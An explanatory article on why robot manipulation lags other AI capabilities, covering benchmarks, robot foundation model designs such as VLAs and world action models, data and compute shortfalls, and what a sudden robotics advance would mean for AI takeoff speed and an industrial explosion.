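# Robotics as the domain where AI lags most, and what a sudden advance would mean for takeoff speed

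## What it means for robotics to lag behind the rest of AI

Robotics is the branch of engineering that builds machines that sense their surroundings and move to carry out tasks. For decades engineers mostly scripted those movements joint by joint, and many factory robots still work this way. In recent years roboticists have turned to the neural networks behind chatbots and coding agents, hoping that one program could learn to fold laundry, sort parts and wash dishes without being reprogrammed for each job. Robotics still lags far behind the rest of AI. In late 2026 AI systems do research mathematics and much professional computer work, while the best robot controllers still fail most trials in tests with real arms and a broad set of tasks.

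Forecasts of how AI will change the economy depend on how long robotics lags behind the rest of AI. Cooking, building, nursing and repair all involve physical work, and AI that can only act through a computer has to rely on people to do it.

### Basic terms

To load a dishwasher, a person takes a plate by the rim, turns it, slides it between two prongs of the rack and lets go. Roboticists call this *manipulation*, which means changing where objects are, or what state they are in, by touching them. Robots do worst at *dexterity*, the fine part of manipulation, such as choosing a grip, pressing just hard enough, and correcting when a wet plate starts to slip. The Information's *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era* gave untangling cables and chopping vegetables as examples of simple tasks that robots still struggle with in 2026.

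A *robot policy* is the program that controls a robot. It takes in sensor data, such as camera images and joint angles, and outputs the next movements. The *embodiment* is the particular body the policy controls, including its arms, hands and sensors. A policy that can load a dishwasher with one pair of arms may fail with another pair that has a different reach or a camera in a different place.

A *general-purpose model* is a large language or multimodal model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, that its makers did not train specifically to control robots. Specialised policies, by contrast, learn from recordings of robots at work. A general-purpose model can still act as a robot policy if someone connects it to a robot. Earlier general-purpose models could plan ("pick up the plate, then open the rack") but left the movements to other software. Astra can specify the exact positions the gripper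 should move to, though it pauses for seconds at a time between movements (Williams 2026, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*).

Researchers mostly compare policies by *success rate*, the share of trials in which the robot completes the whole task, which is a strict measure. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models controlled a simulated humanoid robot with three-fingered hands. Each model practised a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and was then tested on ten new scenes. The dishwasher task counted as a success only if the dish rested in the rack and the robot's hands were clear of it. Five dishes ended up in the rack in 90 attempts. The strongest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 71 out of 100 across all ten tasks with partial credit, and fully succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes.

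Success rate also leaves out time and money. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot policies, estimates that the best language model needs about 30 minutes and $115 of computing for each task it completes on one hard real-robot test. A person would need far less time.

### How large the lag is

The clearest comparison tests one model on both computer-based and physical tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests long jobs on a computer, it scored 72.6%, at roughly 40 minutes per task. The robotics company XDOF had the same model control a real two-armed robot on 16 tasks, 30 times each, and it succeeded in 19.6% of trials. Two months later, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, more than doubled that rate to 41.2% but still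 failed in most trials, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet.

Benchmarks differ in difficulty, so comparing AI with humans on the same test is fairer than comparing raw percentages across tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* put AI agents at 66.3% on the original OSWorld, within six percentage points of people. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 robot policies on simulated manipulation tasks, and the best completed 8.8% of trials, against 76% for experts remotely controlling the same simulated arms. The experts never failed with the real arms, which suggests that control, rather than hardware, was the limiting factor on those tasks.

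The RoboDojo figures date from July 2026, and robot policies have improved since then. Playground tracks five benchmarks and reports the share of tasks that the best available policy completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and then to 43% in three months. General-purpose models produced most of the recent gain, but on the hardest real-robot tasks the best of them still finishes about one in ten.

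### Where robots do not lag

The claim that robotics lags behind the rest of AI needs narrowing, because robots outdo people at plenty of physical work. A fixed industrial arm can weld the same joint on thousands of car frames. It doesn't need general skill, since engineers have programmed it for that one job and arranged the factory around it. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey for the research group Epoch AI, excludes such scripted machines and covers only robots that perceive and decide for themselves. Some of these also do well. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that picks and stows goods as different as books and bags of sweets, works at close to human speed, and roboticists interviewed for the survey put the reliability of such warehouse systems above 99%.

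Getting from place to place is the other strong area. Robots deliver food in several cities and inspect remote infrastructure. The University of Zurich's racing drone Swift beat three champion human pilots in 2023. Humanoid robots can run half marathons, although VerWey (2026), in *Physical AI*, a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, added that they cannot handle tasks requiring dexterity. Self-driving taxis carry passengers at real scale in the United States and China, within limits that UNU, the United Nations University, spelled out: favourable conditions, and remote human backup. (The International Federation of Robotics does not count drones or self-driving cars as robots at all, which is worth remembering when reading its statistics. They face much the same problem of turning sensor readings into safe movement, so they belong in the comparison.)

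The remaining problem is general manipulation in unfamiliar places, meaning many kinds of object-handling in rooms that nobody has arranged for the robot. Rivière and Denain judge the main bottleneck to be *transfer*, the ability to cope with new objects, settings and tasks without extensive retraining. For instance, robots from the company Physical Intelligence have turned a key in a lockbox and in a door at about a fifth of human speed, but nobody has shown them opening a lock they had not practised on.

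Measured success rates also fall in unfamiliar conditions. Stanford HAI reported 89.4% success on RLBench, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and 12% on real household tasks. The two tests differ in more than familiarity, so the gap may overstate the effect of unfamiliarity. Chen and colleagues isolated that effect better by keeping the tasks fixed and varying the backgrounds, lighting, clutter and objects. The leading policy in their tests lost 93% of its score.

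This is also why videos of impressive robots are weak evidence. *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) points out that a viewer may be seeing the one success in a hundred attempts, in a scene laid out to avoid whatever the robot cannot yet do. Most people can try a chatbot and find its limits in an afternoon, but the public cannot test any robot in the same way.

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old child. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox. It describes a pattern but does not explain it or imply that it will last.

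### Catch-up jumps and takeoff speed

A *catch-up jump* is a sudden advance in a lagging domain when methods that already work elsewhere reach it. Robotics may be in the early part of one. Playground rates policies by their odds of outscoring π0, a specialised policy from 2024, on the same benchmark. The leading policy's odds rose 2.4-fold in the year to August 2026 and more than ninefold in the following three months, and language models now hold the top two places. But three months is a short record, and a policy's odds of beating an older one can rise sharply even if it still fails at basic tasks.

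*Takeoff speed* is how quickly AI goes from having large effects on the world to transforming it. Some people expect this to take decades, others a year or less. The term covers two processes that may not happen together.

An *intelligence explosion* is rapid growth in AI's cognitive abilities once AI automates AI research, as each generation of systems designs a better one. Much of this work happens in data centres. It requires chips and electricity, but AI can write and test code without robots.

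An *industrial explosion* is rapid growth in physical production once machines can build more machines without human labour. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between the researchers Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, divides the process into three phases. First, AI tells human workers what to build and how. Autonomous replicators, machines that can produce more of themselves, come next. The last phase is atomically precise manufacturing, or building things atom by atom. The conversation also covers a case for a physical economy that doubles every week and the limits that natural resources would set.

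Dexterous robots matter much more in some of those phases than in others. AI-directed human labour needs none, because people supply the hands, so a lag in robotics does not rule out fast early growth. Autonomous replicators do need them, because a factory that relies on people to route its cables cannot reproduce itself without workers. The lag could therefore open a period in which AI research moves at machine speed while construction moves at human speed. A jump in robotics would shorten that period, by an amount that depends on factors a better robot policy would not change.

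### Three questions

A jump in robot capability would mean the success rate on general manipulation going from low to high within, say, a year or two. Whether that could happen depends largely on what robots lack. If they lack something that general-purpose models already have or will soon acquire, such as a grasp of space and cause, a jump is plausible. If they lack a large body of physical experience that companies have to collect in real time, progress should be steadier. The recent data do not settle this, and forecasts vary widely with the trend used. Playground calculates that the best system would finish nine in ten of the hardest real-robot tasks within a year at the pace since September, but about a quarter at the pace of the past two years.

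After a jump in robot skill, the pace of an industrial explosion would still depend on how fast factories could build robots and how fast people could put them to use. A policy is software that its owner can copy to every suitable robot overnight, but those robots have to be built first. VerWey notes that batteries, motors and sensors improve far more slowly than algorithms, and that component makers lack common standards, which keeps production runs small and costs high. Installations have also fallen well short of plans before. In 2011 the electronics manufacturer Foxconn announced that it would deploy a million robots by 2014, but by 2016 it had deployed 40,000. A sceptic can therefore accept that a jump in skill is likely and still expect a slow industrial explosion. An optimist would reply that Foxconn was buying robots with narrow skills, and that demand for a machine able to do most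 manual jobs would attract far more money and effort.

A sudden advance in robotics would not necessarily mean that AI everywhere is about to speed up. A field that starts far behind can move quickly by borrowing what others have already worked out, while the leading fields have nobody to borrow from. If robots improved as a by-product of greater general ability, other lagging domains might advance in the same way, but an advance that came from training aimed at robots would be much weaker evidence about those domains.

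Playground's figures show how hard these causes are to separate. A language model's coding skill mostly predicts how well it controls robots. But GPT-6.2 Astra rates 362 points above what its coding and general-intelligence scores predict, which makes its odds of outscoring a rival roughly eight times what they would otherwise be. Playground believes that AI companies have begun to fine-tune their models for robot use, but concedes that public results cannot yet identify the cause. If it is right, the latest general-purpose models are already slightly specialized for robots, and their gains on robots are weaker evidence about the rest of AI.

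## How robot foundation models turn images and words into motion

A *foundation model* is a large neural network trained on broad data and then adapted to many uses. A robot foundation model is one whose output moves a machine. Building one is difficult because the internet has many pictures and descriptions of kitchens but almost no record of how far a particular robot's elbow should bend in the next fiftieth of a second. Most designers now teach a vision-language model to produce these movements by training it further on robot recordings. Others start from a video model, and since 2026 some have used a general-purpose model without further training and ordinary software for the geometry.

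### Language models as planners

Google's SayCan, from 2022, used a language model to choose from a menu. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, gave a wheeled, one-armed robot 551 skills, such as finding a sponge or going to a table, each with a short text label. A language model asked to help with a spilled drink might suggest a vacuum cleaner that the robot doesn't have. So the researchers had PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), do nothing but score the labels on the menu. A second network estimated how likely each skill was to succeed from the robot's current position. The robot then ran the skill with the highest product:

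score = p(skill is a useful next step) × p(skill succeeds from here)

Suppose "pick up the sponge" scores 0.6 for usefulness but only 0.1 for feasibility, because no sponge is in view, while "find a sponge" scores 0.3 for usefulness and 0.9 for feasibility. Multiplying each pair of scores gives 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge first. The system adds that step to the text, scores the possible actions again, and continues until the top choice is "done".

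Across 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, human raters judged 84% of the plans correct, and the robot carried out 74% of the instructions. Without the feasibility scores, only 67% of the plans were correct. Replacing PaLM with a weaker language model cut execution from 74% to 61%, which was early evidence that better language models improve robots' performance. But the language model only helped the robot choose skills, not carry them out. When the team added skills for opening and closing drawers, all 21 plans were correct, but the robot completed only a third of them.

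### RT-2: movements written as text

Google DeepMind's *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown et al., 2023) had a model write out a robot's movements instead of choosing from a menu of skills. It describes each movement by the change in the gripper's position along three axes, the change in its rotation about three axes, how far the gripper opens, and a flag for ending the task. It divides the range of each quantity except the flag into 256 equal bins, so a movement becomes eight whole numbers. For example, "1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255" is one step in picking up a chocolate bar. Because these numbers can be written as text, a vision-language model can learn to output them when given a camera image and a question about what the robot should do. Kadam and Parsa (2026) count RT-2 as the first vision-language-action model (VLA) in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works.

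Thirteen robots made the recordings over 17 months in an office kitchen. Brohan and colleagues mixed these with the web data from RT-2's original training so that the model would not forget what it had learned from it. They ran about 6,000 trials. On familiar tasks, RT-2 did about as well as RT-1, a far smaller network trained on the same robot recordings. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, it succeeded about twice as often as RT-1. It could also push a can onto a picture of a heart or put a strawberry in the bowl with similar fruit, though no robot recording showed these tasks.

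Web training let RT-2 apply the physical skills in its robot data to new objects and instructions, but it added no new motions. The largest version, with 55 billion parameters, was far too large to run on the robot itself, so it ran on Google's chips in the cloud and issued one to three commands a second. A version with 5 billion parameters issued about five a second.

### A backbone and an action network

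Later designers kept the pretrained vision-language model as a *backbone* but stopped using it to generate movements. In Physical Intelligence's π0, the backbone has 3 billion parameters and processes the camera images and the instruction. A second network of 300 million parameters, called the *action expert*, combines the backbone's internal results with the robot's joint angles and outputs the movements (Black, Brown and colleagues, *π0*, 2024).

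The action expert outputs future movements in batches called *action chunks*. Each of π0's chunks contains 50 movements, which is one second of motion at 50 commands a second. Chunks compensate for the slowness of the large network, which has to run only once per chunk. They also limit compounding errors. A policy that picks every movement separately makes a small mistake each time, and these mistakes add up until the arm reaches a position unlike anything in its training.

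Most current VLAs share this layout. Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025) pairs a 4-billion-parameter backbone with an 860-million-parameter action expert and outputs joint angles 50 times a second. Google DeepMind's newest robot model, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced in November, is also a VLA. During training, an untrained action expert sends large, noisy corrections back into the backbone, which can erase the knowledge that made the backbone useful. Physical Intelligence's remedy, *knowledge insulation*, blocks those corrections and teaches the backbone about movement from a coarser, text-like version of the actions.

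### Flow matching, one joint at a time

Often more than one movement is right. People reaching past a cup sometimes go left of it and sometimes right, and a network trained to minimise its average error over both kinds of recording may choose a path between the two, which hits the cup. *Flow matching*, which is related to the diffusion method used in image generators, avoids this by starting from random numbers and adjusting them, in a few steps, towards one plausible movement.

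*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), a report by the robotics team of the phone maker Xiaomi, gives the formulas. Let *a* be a recorded movement, ε random noise from a bell curve centred on zero, and τ a number between 0 and 1 that sets the mix. The noisy action is

ã = τ·a + (1 − τ)·ε

so τ = 0 gives pure noise and τ = 1 gives the recorded movement. The action network *v* receives this blend, the value of τ, the robot's state *s*, and the backbone's processing of the observation *o* and the instruction *l*. Its output is a velocity, meaning how fast and in which direction the blend should change as τ rises. Training minimises the squared gap between that output and the true velocity *u*:

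L = ‖ v(o, l, s, ã, τ) − u ‖²

As τ rises, the blend changes at the rate u = a − ε, the recorded movement minus the noise. (Black and colleagues print the difference the other way round, but their own rule for generating movements works only with this sign.)

To generate a movement, the robot's computer draws random noise and takes five steps of size 0.2:

ã(τ + 0.2) = ã(τ) + 0.2·v

Suppose the command for a single elbow joint starts at a random value of 0.3, in units where the noise typically falls between −1 and 1. If the recordings contain one good command, +0.8, the ideal velocity is constant at 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and each of five equal steps adds 0.1. If they contain two equally common commands, +0.8 and −0.8, for passing the cup on either side, the ideal network outputs the average velocity of all the blends of noise and recorded command that could have produced the current value.

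| τ | One good answer: value | Velocity | Two good answers: value | Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.24 | −0.24 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.19 | −0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 2.61 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | – | 0.80 | – |

When there are two possible answers, +0.8 and −0.8, the value first drifts towards zero, their useless average. At τ = 0.6, a value of 0.17 is nearly three times as likely to have come from +0.8 as from −0.8, and the last two steps carry it to +0.8. A start of −0.30 would have ended at −0.8. The random noise at the start therefore determines which side of the cup the arm goes to.

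In a real policy, every joint and every moment in the chunk go through these steps together, which keeps the motion consistent. The extra steps add little computation because only the small action network repeats. Xiaomi's mid-sized model has 4.4 billion parameters in the backbone and 604 million in the action network, and the backbone runs once for all five steps. π0 takes ten steps and produces a whole chunk in 73 milliseconds on a high-end desktop graphics processor.

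### Control frequency

*Control frequency* is the number of commands a robot receives each second, in hertz (Hz). A standing humanoid needs a high control frequency to keep its balance. It behaves roughly like a stick with its weight a metre above the floor, and by the textbook formula for a falling pendulum, its lean doubles about every 0.22 seconds without correction. At one correction a second, a one-degree lean would pass twenty degrees before the next correction. At 50 a second, it would grow by about 6% between corrections.

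Tasks that involve contact leave just as little room for error. A gripper pushing a plug at five centimetres a second travels 17 millimetres between commands at RT-2's fastest command rate and a quarter of a millimetre at 200 commands a second. Cameras also miss much of the relevant information. *T-WLA* (2026) gives the example of inserting a plug, where vision guides the approach but touch registers the resistance when the plug meets the socket.

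Predicting 50 movements at a time lets a policy send commands more often, but it doesn't supply new images more often. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) separates the effects of these two rates for OpenVLA-OFT, a policy that executes eight movements per chunk. At 20 Hz the simulated arm moves for 400 milliseconds on one set of images, and at 5 Hz for 1.6 seconds. Success fell at the slower rate, and the researchers attributed about 78% of the loss to moving blind, without new images, and 12% to having fewer decisions within the time limit. For π0.5, which predicts new movements every five steps, the time limit accounted for most of the loss. Objects in this simulator stay put unless something touches them, so moving blind would probably cause more failures in a real kitchen with people in it.

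A robot stops every second or so if it waits for each new chunk of movements, and it jerks if it switches chunks abruptly. *Real-time chunking* computes the next chunk while the current one is still running. It first fixes the movements the robot will make during the computation, and the network then fills in the rest so that the two chunks join smoothly. The method works on existing policies without retraining.

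Simply running the same network faster does not work. *DAM-VLA* (2026) reports that raising one VLA's control rate from 25 Hz to 100 Hz cut its average success from 41% to 22%. The cameras supplied no extra frames, so the training data paired the same image with several different movements, and the policy learned to hesitate. Even at 25 Hz, the VLA scored zero on washing hands and assembling Lego.

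Many designers have responded by splitting the policy into a slow part and a fast part. The humanoid maker Figure built *Helix* from a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model that runs 7 to 9 times a second and an 80-million-parameter policy that runs 200 times a second. The large model compresses the scene and the instruction into a list of numbers, called a *latent vector*, and writes it to shared memory. The small policy reads the latest vector, combines it with the latest camera image and hand positions, and sets 35 joints and other degrees of freedom across the fingers, wrists, torso and head. Each of its 200 commands a second can respond to new sensor data, unlike the later movements in a π0 chunk. Because the vector is always slightly out of date, Figure builds the same delay into training.

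Figure trained Helix on about 500 hours of teleoperation, in which people steered the robots remotely, and runs both networks on the robot itself. The results on Helix's page come from Figure and include no success rates. The version described there controls only the upper body. Walking and balancing require coordinating the legs, waist and arms at once, which many humanoid designers leave to a separate whole-body controller. One such controller, SONIC, has at most 42 million parameters and was trained on 700 hours of human motion capture.

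The same split works for touch. T-WLA adds a controller that reacts to changes in contact without rerunning the vision network. After 30 demonstrations per task, it averaged 51% on four contact-rich tasks, compared with 23% for a rival policy. *NeuroVLA* (2026) puts a small controller, loosely modelled on the spinal cord, on its own chip, where it responds in 2.19 milliseconds.

### World action models

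A VLA's backbone has learned what things are called and what they look like from images paired with text, but the VLA learns physics only from the robot recordings. *World action models* (WAMs) are instead built on a model that generates video, which has already learned how cloth falls and how cups tip. A VLA learns the probability of a chunk of movements given what the robot senses and the instruction, while a WAM learns the joint probability of the movements and the future camera images.

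The best-known example is DreamZero, from *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026). It is built on a 14-billion-parameter video generator (*Unifying Embodied Foundation Models via a Model-to-Policy Formulation*, 2026). It generates future video and robot movements together through flow matching, so a predicted movement has to agree with the predicted picture of its result. After the robot moves, the system replaces the imagined frames with real ones, so errors in the imagined video don't build up. DreamZero learned from about 500 hours of varied robot recordings, and its developers report that it makes more than twice the average progress of leading VLAs on unfamiliar tasks and in unfamiliar places.

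Generating video takes a lot of computation. DreamZero reaches about seven updates a second only after a 38-fold speed-up, and *ZimaBlue* (2026) identifies the computation required for video prediction inside the control loop as a basic drawback of the approach. *Fast-WAM* (2026) therefore tested whether the robot needs the predicted video at all, by keeping video prediction during training and switching it off when the robot was working. The policy took 190 milliseconds per run, more than four times faster than WAMs that generate video first, and did about as well as leading systems. The paper concludes that video prediction may help mainly through what the network learns from it.

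*Latent Action as Intention Enables Efficient Future Imagination for World Action Models* (2026) disputes this. In matched comparisons, Fast-WAM generalised worse than versions that predict the future while acting, especially with few robot demonstrations. The paper's compromise, LAWA, predicts a compact code for the intended change rather than whole images. On a simulated kitchen benchmark, it beat Fast-WAM by 9.6 percentage points when demonstrations were scarce and by 4.5 when they were plentiful. It also had 43% less delay than full video prediction. Predicting the future therefore seems to help, most of all when robot data is scarce, but the robot may not need to predict whole images.

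The distinction between the two families is already blurring. Physical Intelligence's π0.7, a VLA, uses a small video-style model to generate images of the next subgoal, and some WAM designers are adding language-style reasoning.

### General-purpose models with a pose interface

Anyone with a general-purpose model and a robot arm can skip robot training and have the model name a *target pose*, meaning where the gripper should be and how it should be turned. Ordinary software then works out the joint angles, a calculation called *inverse kinematics*. Take a flat arm with two links of 30 centimetres and a target 30 centimetres forward and 30 up. By the law of cosines,

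cos(elbow) = (30² + 30² − 30² − 30²) / (2 × 30 × 30) = 0

so the elbow bends by 90 degrees, with the upper link either flat along the table or pointing straight up. Real arms have six or seven joints and need numerical methods, but engineers solved that problem long ago, with no learning involved.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built such an interface for GPT-6 Astra in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*. At each turn the model receives three camera views, the positions of both grippers, the joint angles, and a text history of its earlier moves. It must then call one of two tools, either to request a motion or to give up. To request a motion, it gives a position, an orientation and a gripper opening for one or both arms. Software checks whether the arm can reach the target. If it can't, the model gets an error message and nothing moves. Otherwise the software plans a path through the joint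 angles and runs it at 25 commands a second. The model then receives new images and the gap between the pose it requested and the pose the arm reached.

Zhang and colleagues left out ready-made skills such as "pick" and "place" because these would do part of the job for the model. The model alone chooses where the gripper goes. GPT-5.5 failed almost every trial with the same interface, so the software around the model cannot explain Astra's much higher score.

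Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, used relative commands instead: a shift in metres, a rotation, a gripper value between 0 and 1, and a limit on how long the arm may keep trying. The model can also look up images from earlier in the attempt. Neither interface guarantees a safe movement. The software checks that the arm can physically make the motion, but the model must avoid obstacles and judge how hard to press. The model also supplies no corrections between targets. If it pauses for seconds between moves, that rules out catching, balancing and most work that depends on feeling resistance.

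### Speed, size and what each inherits

The speeds below come from different computers and tasks, so only the large gaps mean much.

| | VLA | World action model | General-purpose model with a pose interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts from | A vision-language model | A video generator | A finished general-purpose model |
| Size | Mostly 3–7 billion parameters, some under 1 billion | 14 billion for DreamZero | Too large to run on a robot |
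| Time per decision | 73 ms per chunk for π0 | About 140 ms for DreamZero, 190 ms for Fast-WAM | Seconds |
| Robot data | About 500 hours for Helix, 10,000 for π0 | About 500 hours for DreamZero | None added |
| Main inheritance from the internet | Names and looks of objects, following instructions | How scenes change over time | Language, reasoning and spatial geometry |

Even a small policy may not be able to run on the robot. In Kadam and Parsa's survey, almost every VLA with reported hardware ran on a desktop or data-centre processor. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling the Robotic Revolution*, analysed π0, DreamZero and a humanoid VLA from Nvidia, and concluded that smooth humanoid dexterity needs substantially more computing power, memory bandwidth and energy efficiency than current systems provide. One way around this is to run part of the model in the cloud. Google split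 an earlier Gemini Robotics model between a backbone in the cloud and a small decoder on the robot. Together they took about a quarter of a second to respond, while the arm received 50 commands a second. But a robot that relies on the cloud needs a fallback for when the connection drops.

VLAs gain less from their pretrained backbones than their design suggests. When Physical Intelligence tested which parts of π0.5's training mattered, web data mainly helped with objects missing from the robot recordings, and its effect on overall task success was not statistically significant. Recordings from other robots and other homes helped more. In another test, the instruction had little effect on what many VLAs did, and their success fell from about 95% to under 30% when researchers changed the camera angle or the robot's starting position. A policy may have memorised only a few dozen scenes even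 if its backbone can recognise thousands of objects.

These differences affect how quickly progress elsewhere in AI could reach robots. A new general-purpose model can drive an arm through a pose interface on the day it is released. To benefit from a better backbone, a VLA team has to retrain on its robot data and check that the action expert still works, and a WAM team has to do the same with a better video generator. Zhou and colleagues describe a hybrid, Harness VLA, that leaves planning to the general-purpose model and calls a frozen VLA for the contact-rich parts. SayCan divided the work in the same way, but with a far weaker planner and a far less flexible set of skills. The hybrid's planner can improve as fast as general-purpose models do, but its contact skills still have to be learned from robot data.

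## Explanations of the lag and what each predicts

Roboticists agree that manipulation lags, but they disagree about what is missing. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes a formal debate among six of them, held at a conference in Atlanta in May 2025, on whether "data will solve robotics and automation". Others blame small computing budgets, the lack of a sense of touch, or the distance between robot laboratories and the companies with the best general-purpose models. Training recordings accumulate hour by hour, a company can rent computing power within months, and new touch sensors take years to engineer. Each explanation therefore implies a forecast of how suddenly the lag could end.

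### Missing data

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at UC Berkeley who co-founded the parcel-sorting company Ambi Robotics, produced the best-known estimate of the shortage of robot training data. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, Goldberg (2025) estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset at the time held about one year of recordings.

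Goldberg credits the conversion to a social media post by Kevin Black, the lead author of π0, and prints no working. Ordinary reading speeds reproduce it. Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, assumes 300 words a minute and 1.3 tokens per word, a token being a word or a piece of one. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, puts the largest models at tens of trillions of tokens. With 20 trillion, and a reader who never sleeps:

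300 × 1.3 = 390 tokens a minute ≈ 205 million tokens a year

20 trillion ÷ 205 million ≈ 98,000 years

The answer moves with the model. The 2 trillion tokens behind Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, would take the same reader under 10,000 years.

The estimate also depends on Goldberg's assumption that an hour of reading and an hour of robot recording are equally useful to a neural network, which nobody has measured. If anything, he expects robots to need more data, because motion has more dimensions than language. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he contrasted a sentence, which is a single string of words from a vocabulary of some 20,000, with a hand that can move in about 20 independent ways. But the number of possibilities is a weak guide to how much data a model needs. Twenty joints with ten settings each allow 10²⁰ poses, while there are about 10⁸⁶ possible 20-word strings from that vocabulary,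 and models learned language after seeing a tiny fraction of them. Motions do outnumber sentences, because a motion is a long sequence of poses, but two nearly identical motions usually have nearly identical results.

Chris Paxton worked the sum out differently on the robotics blog itcanthink, in *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* Paxton assumed that a robot records ten useful tokens a second, so that one robot running nonstop would need about 6,300 years to match Llama 2. Allowing for idle time and repetitive footage raised that to 70,000 robot-years. Paxton then spread the work over 1,000 robots and supposed that simulation and human video could each cut the need for robot data tenfold:

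70,000 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 10 ÷ 10 = 0.7 years

Paxton thought this would cost around a billion dollars, but noted that the two factors of ten multiply only if a model learns different things from simulation and video. If it learns the same things from both, the project takes seven years, and if neither can replace robot data, it takes 70. For a model trained on 20 trillion tokens, all of these figures grow tenfold.

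Companies have collected far more data than Goldberg's one year. Around 2023, the largest datasets in robotics research held a few tens of hours, according to a researcher quoted in IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*. In 2026, Xiaomi trained on over 100,000 hours of data from handheld grippers. 量子位's *冲刺全球首个100万小时具身数据！三家国产公司，联手了* (2026) reports 232,000 hours of data for the Chinese model Riemann-1.0, whose developer aims for a million by the end of the year. The Robot Report put the figure for GEN-1, from the start-up Generalist AI, at half a million hours. In November, Nvidia released 100,000 hours of a million-hour collection of people working by hand (O'Shei, 2026, *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*).

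| Collection | What it records | Hours | Years, nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 (2024) | Robots | 10,000 | 1.1 |
| Nine open datasets combined (2026) | Robots, real and simulated | 11,000 | 1.3 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 (2026) | People with handheld grippers | 100,000 | 11 |
| Riemann-1.0 (2026) | Robot training data | 232,000 | 26 |
| GEN-1 (2026) | Real-world data | 500,000 | 57 |
| Nvidia's Human-1M (2026) | People, with head and hand tracking | 1,000,000 | 114 |

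The largest dataset grew a hundredfold in about two years. Goldberg's estimate of a 100,000-year wait assumed that collectors would keep adding about one year of data per year, but they have added it faster. If that growth continued, the largest dataset would pass 100,000 years of data in late 2029.

That extrapolation is too optimistic, because the fastest growth is in recordings of people with no robot present. O'Shei points out that such video lacks any particular robot's joint torques and touch signals, although Nvidia's tracking makes it much easier to map a hand's path onto a gripper. Recordings of general-purpose robots seem to have grown far less. Xiaomi's post-training set includes about 7,200 hours from its own robots, and the nine open datasets that *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) combines total just over 11,000 hours, about as much as π0 had in 2024.

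Hours are also a poor measure of what a policy can learn. In 虎嗅网's *具身智能数据竞争转向效率* (2026), four practitioners argued that talk of a million hours mostly comes from converting language-model token counts, and that nobody can yet prove or disprove it. One of them, Peng Pai, said that a vehicle may learn almost nothing from 100 kilometres along an empty road at noon, while one plastic bag at a busy market junction can expose a disagreement between its cameras and laser scanner. Similarly, Ambi's machines have collected 22 years of data in four years by sorting over 100 million parcels, but all of it concerns parcels.

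Other kinds of data fill part of the gap. In *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, Lin, Arora and colleagues trained 89 policies on various data mixtures and ran them 58,000 times in simulation and 2,835 times on real robots. Adding image-and-text data or recordings from other robots substantially improved performance on unseen tasks and under changed lighting, backgrounds and camera settings. It made no statistically significant difference on tasks the policies had already been trained on. Generalist AI reports a stronger result for GEN-1. By the company's own figures, GEN-1 averaged 99% success on tasks the company calls simple, with one hour of robot data per task, while earlier models averaged 64%.

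Goldberg expects data to produce general-purpose robots eventually. He thinks the way to get there is to put robots into paid work using conventional engineering, as Ambi and the robotaxi company Waymo have done, and collect data while they work. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he ruled out humanoid butlers and surgeons within ten years. On this view, robots improve steadily, at a pace set by data collection. Cheap human recordings could make progress much faster than Goldberg allowed. How much faster depends on how well they substitute for robot data at scale, which scaling experiments can measure.

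### Little compute

Epoch AI found that the largest manipulation models typically train with about 1% of the computing power that frontier models in other fields use. Training Physical Intelligence's π0.5 took about 6 × 10²² floating-point operations, and Nvidia's humanoid model GR00T N1.5 took about 6 × 10²³. xAI's Grok 4, released a month after GR00T N1.5, took 5 × 10²⁶, about 800 times as much as Nvidia's model.

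An optimist can see this as room for rapid progress. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 70 times as much computing power to train as GPT-3. If robot policies improve with scale as language models have, a company could make a comparable leap in one step without waiting for the frontier to advance, because the chips already exist and language-model developers have already debugged the training methods.

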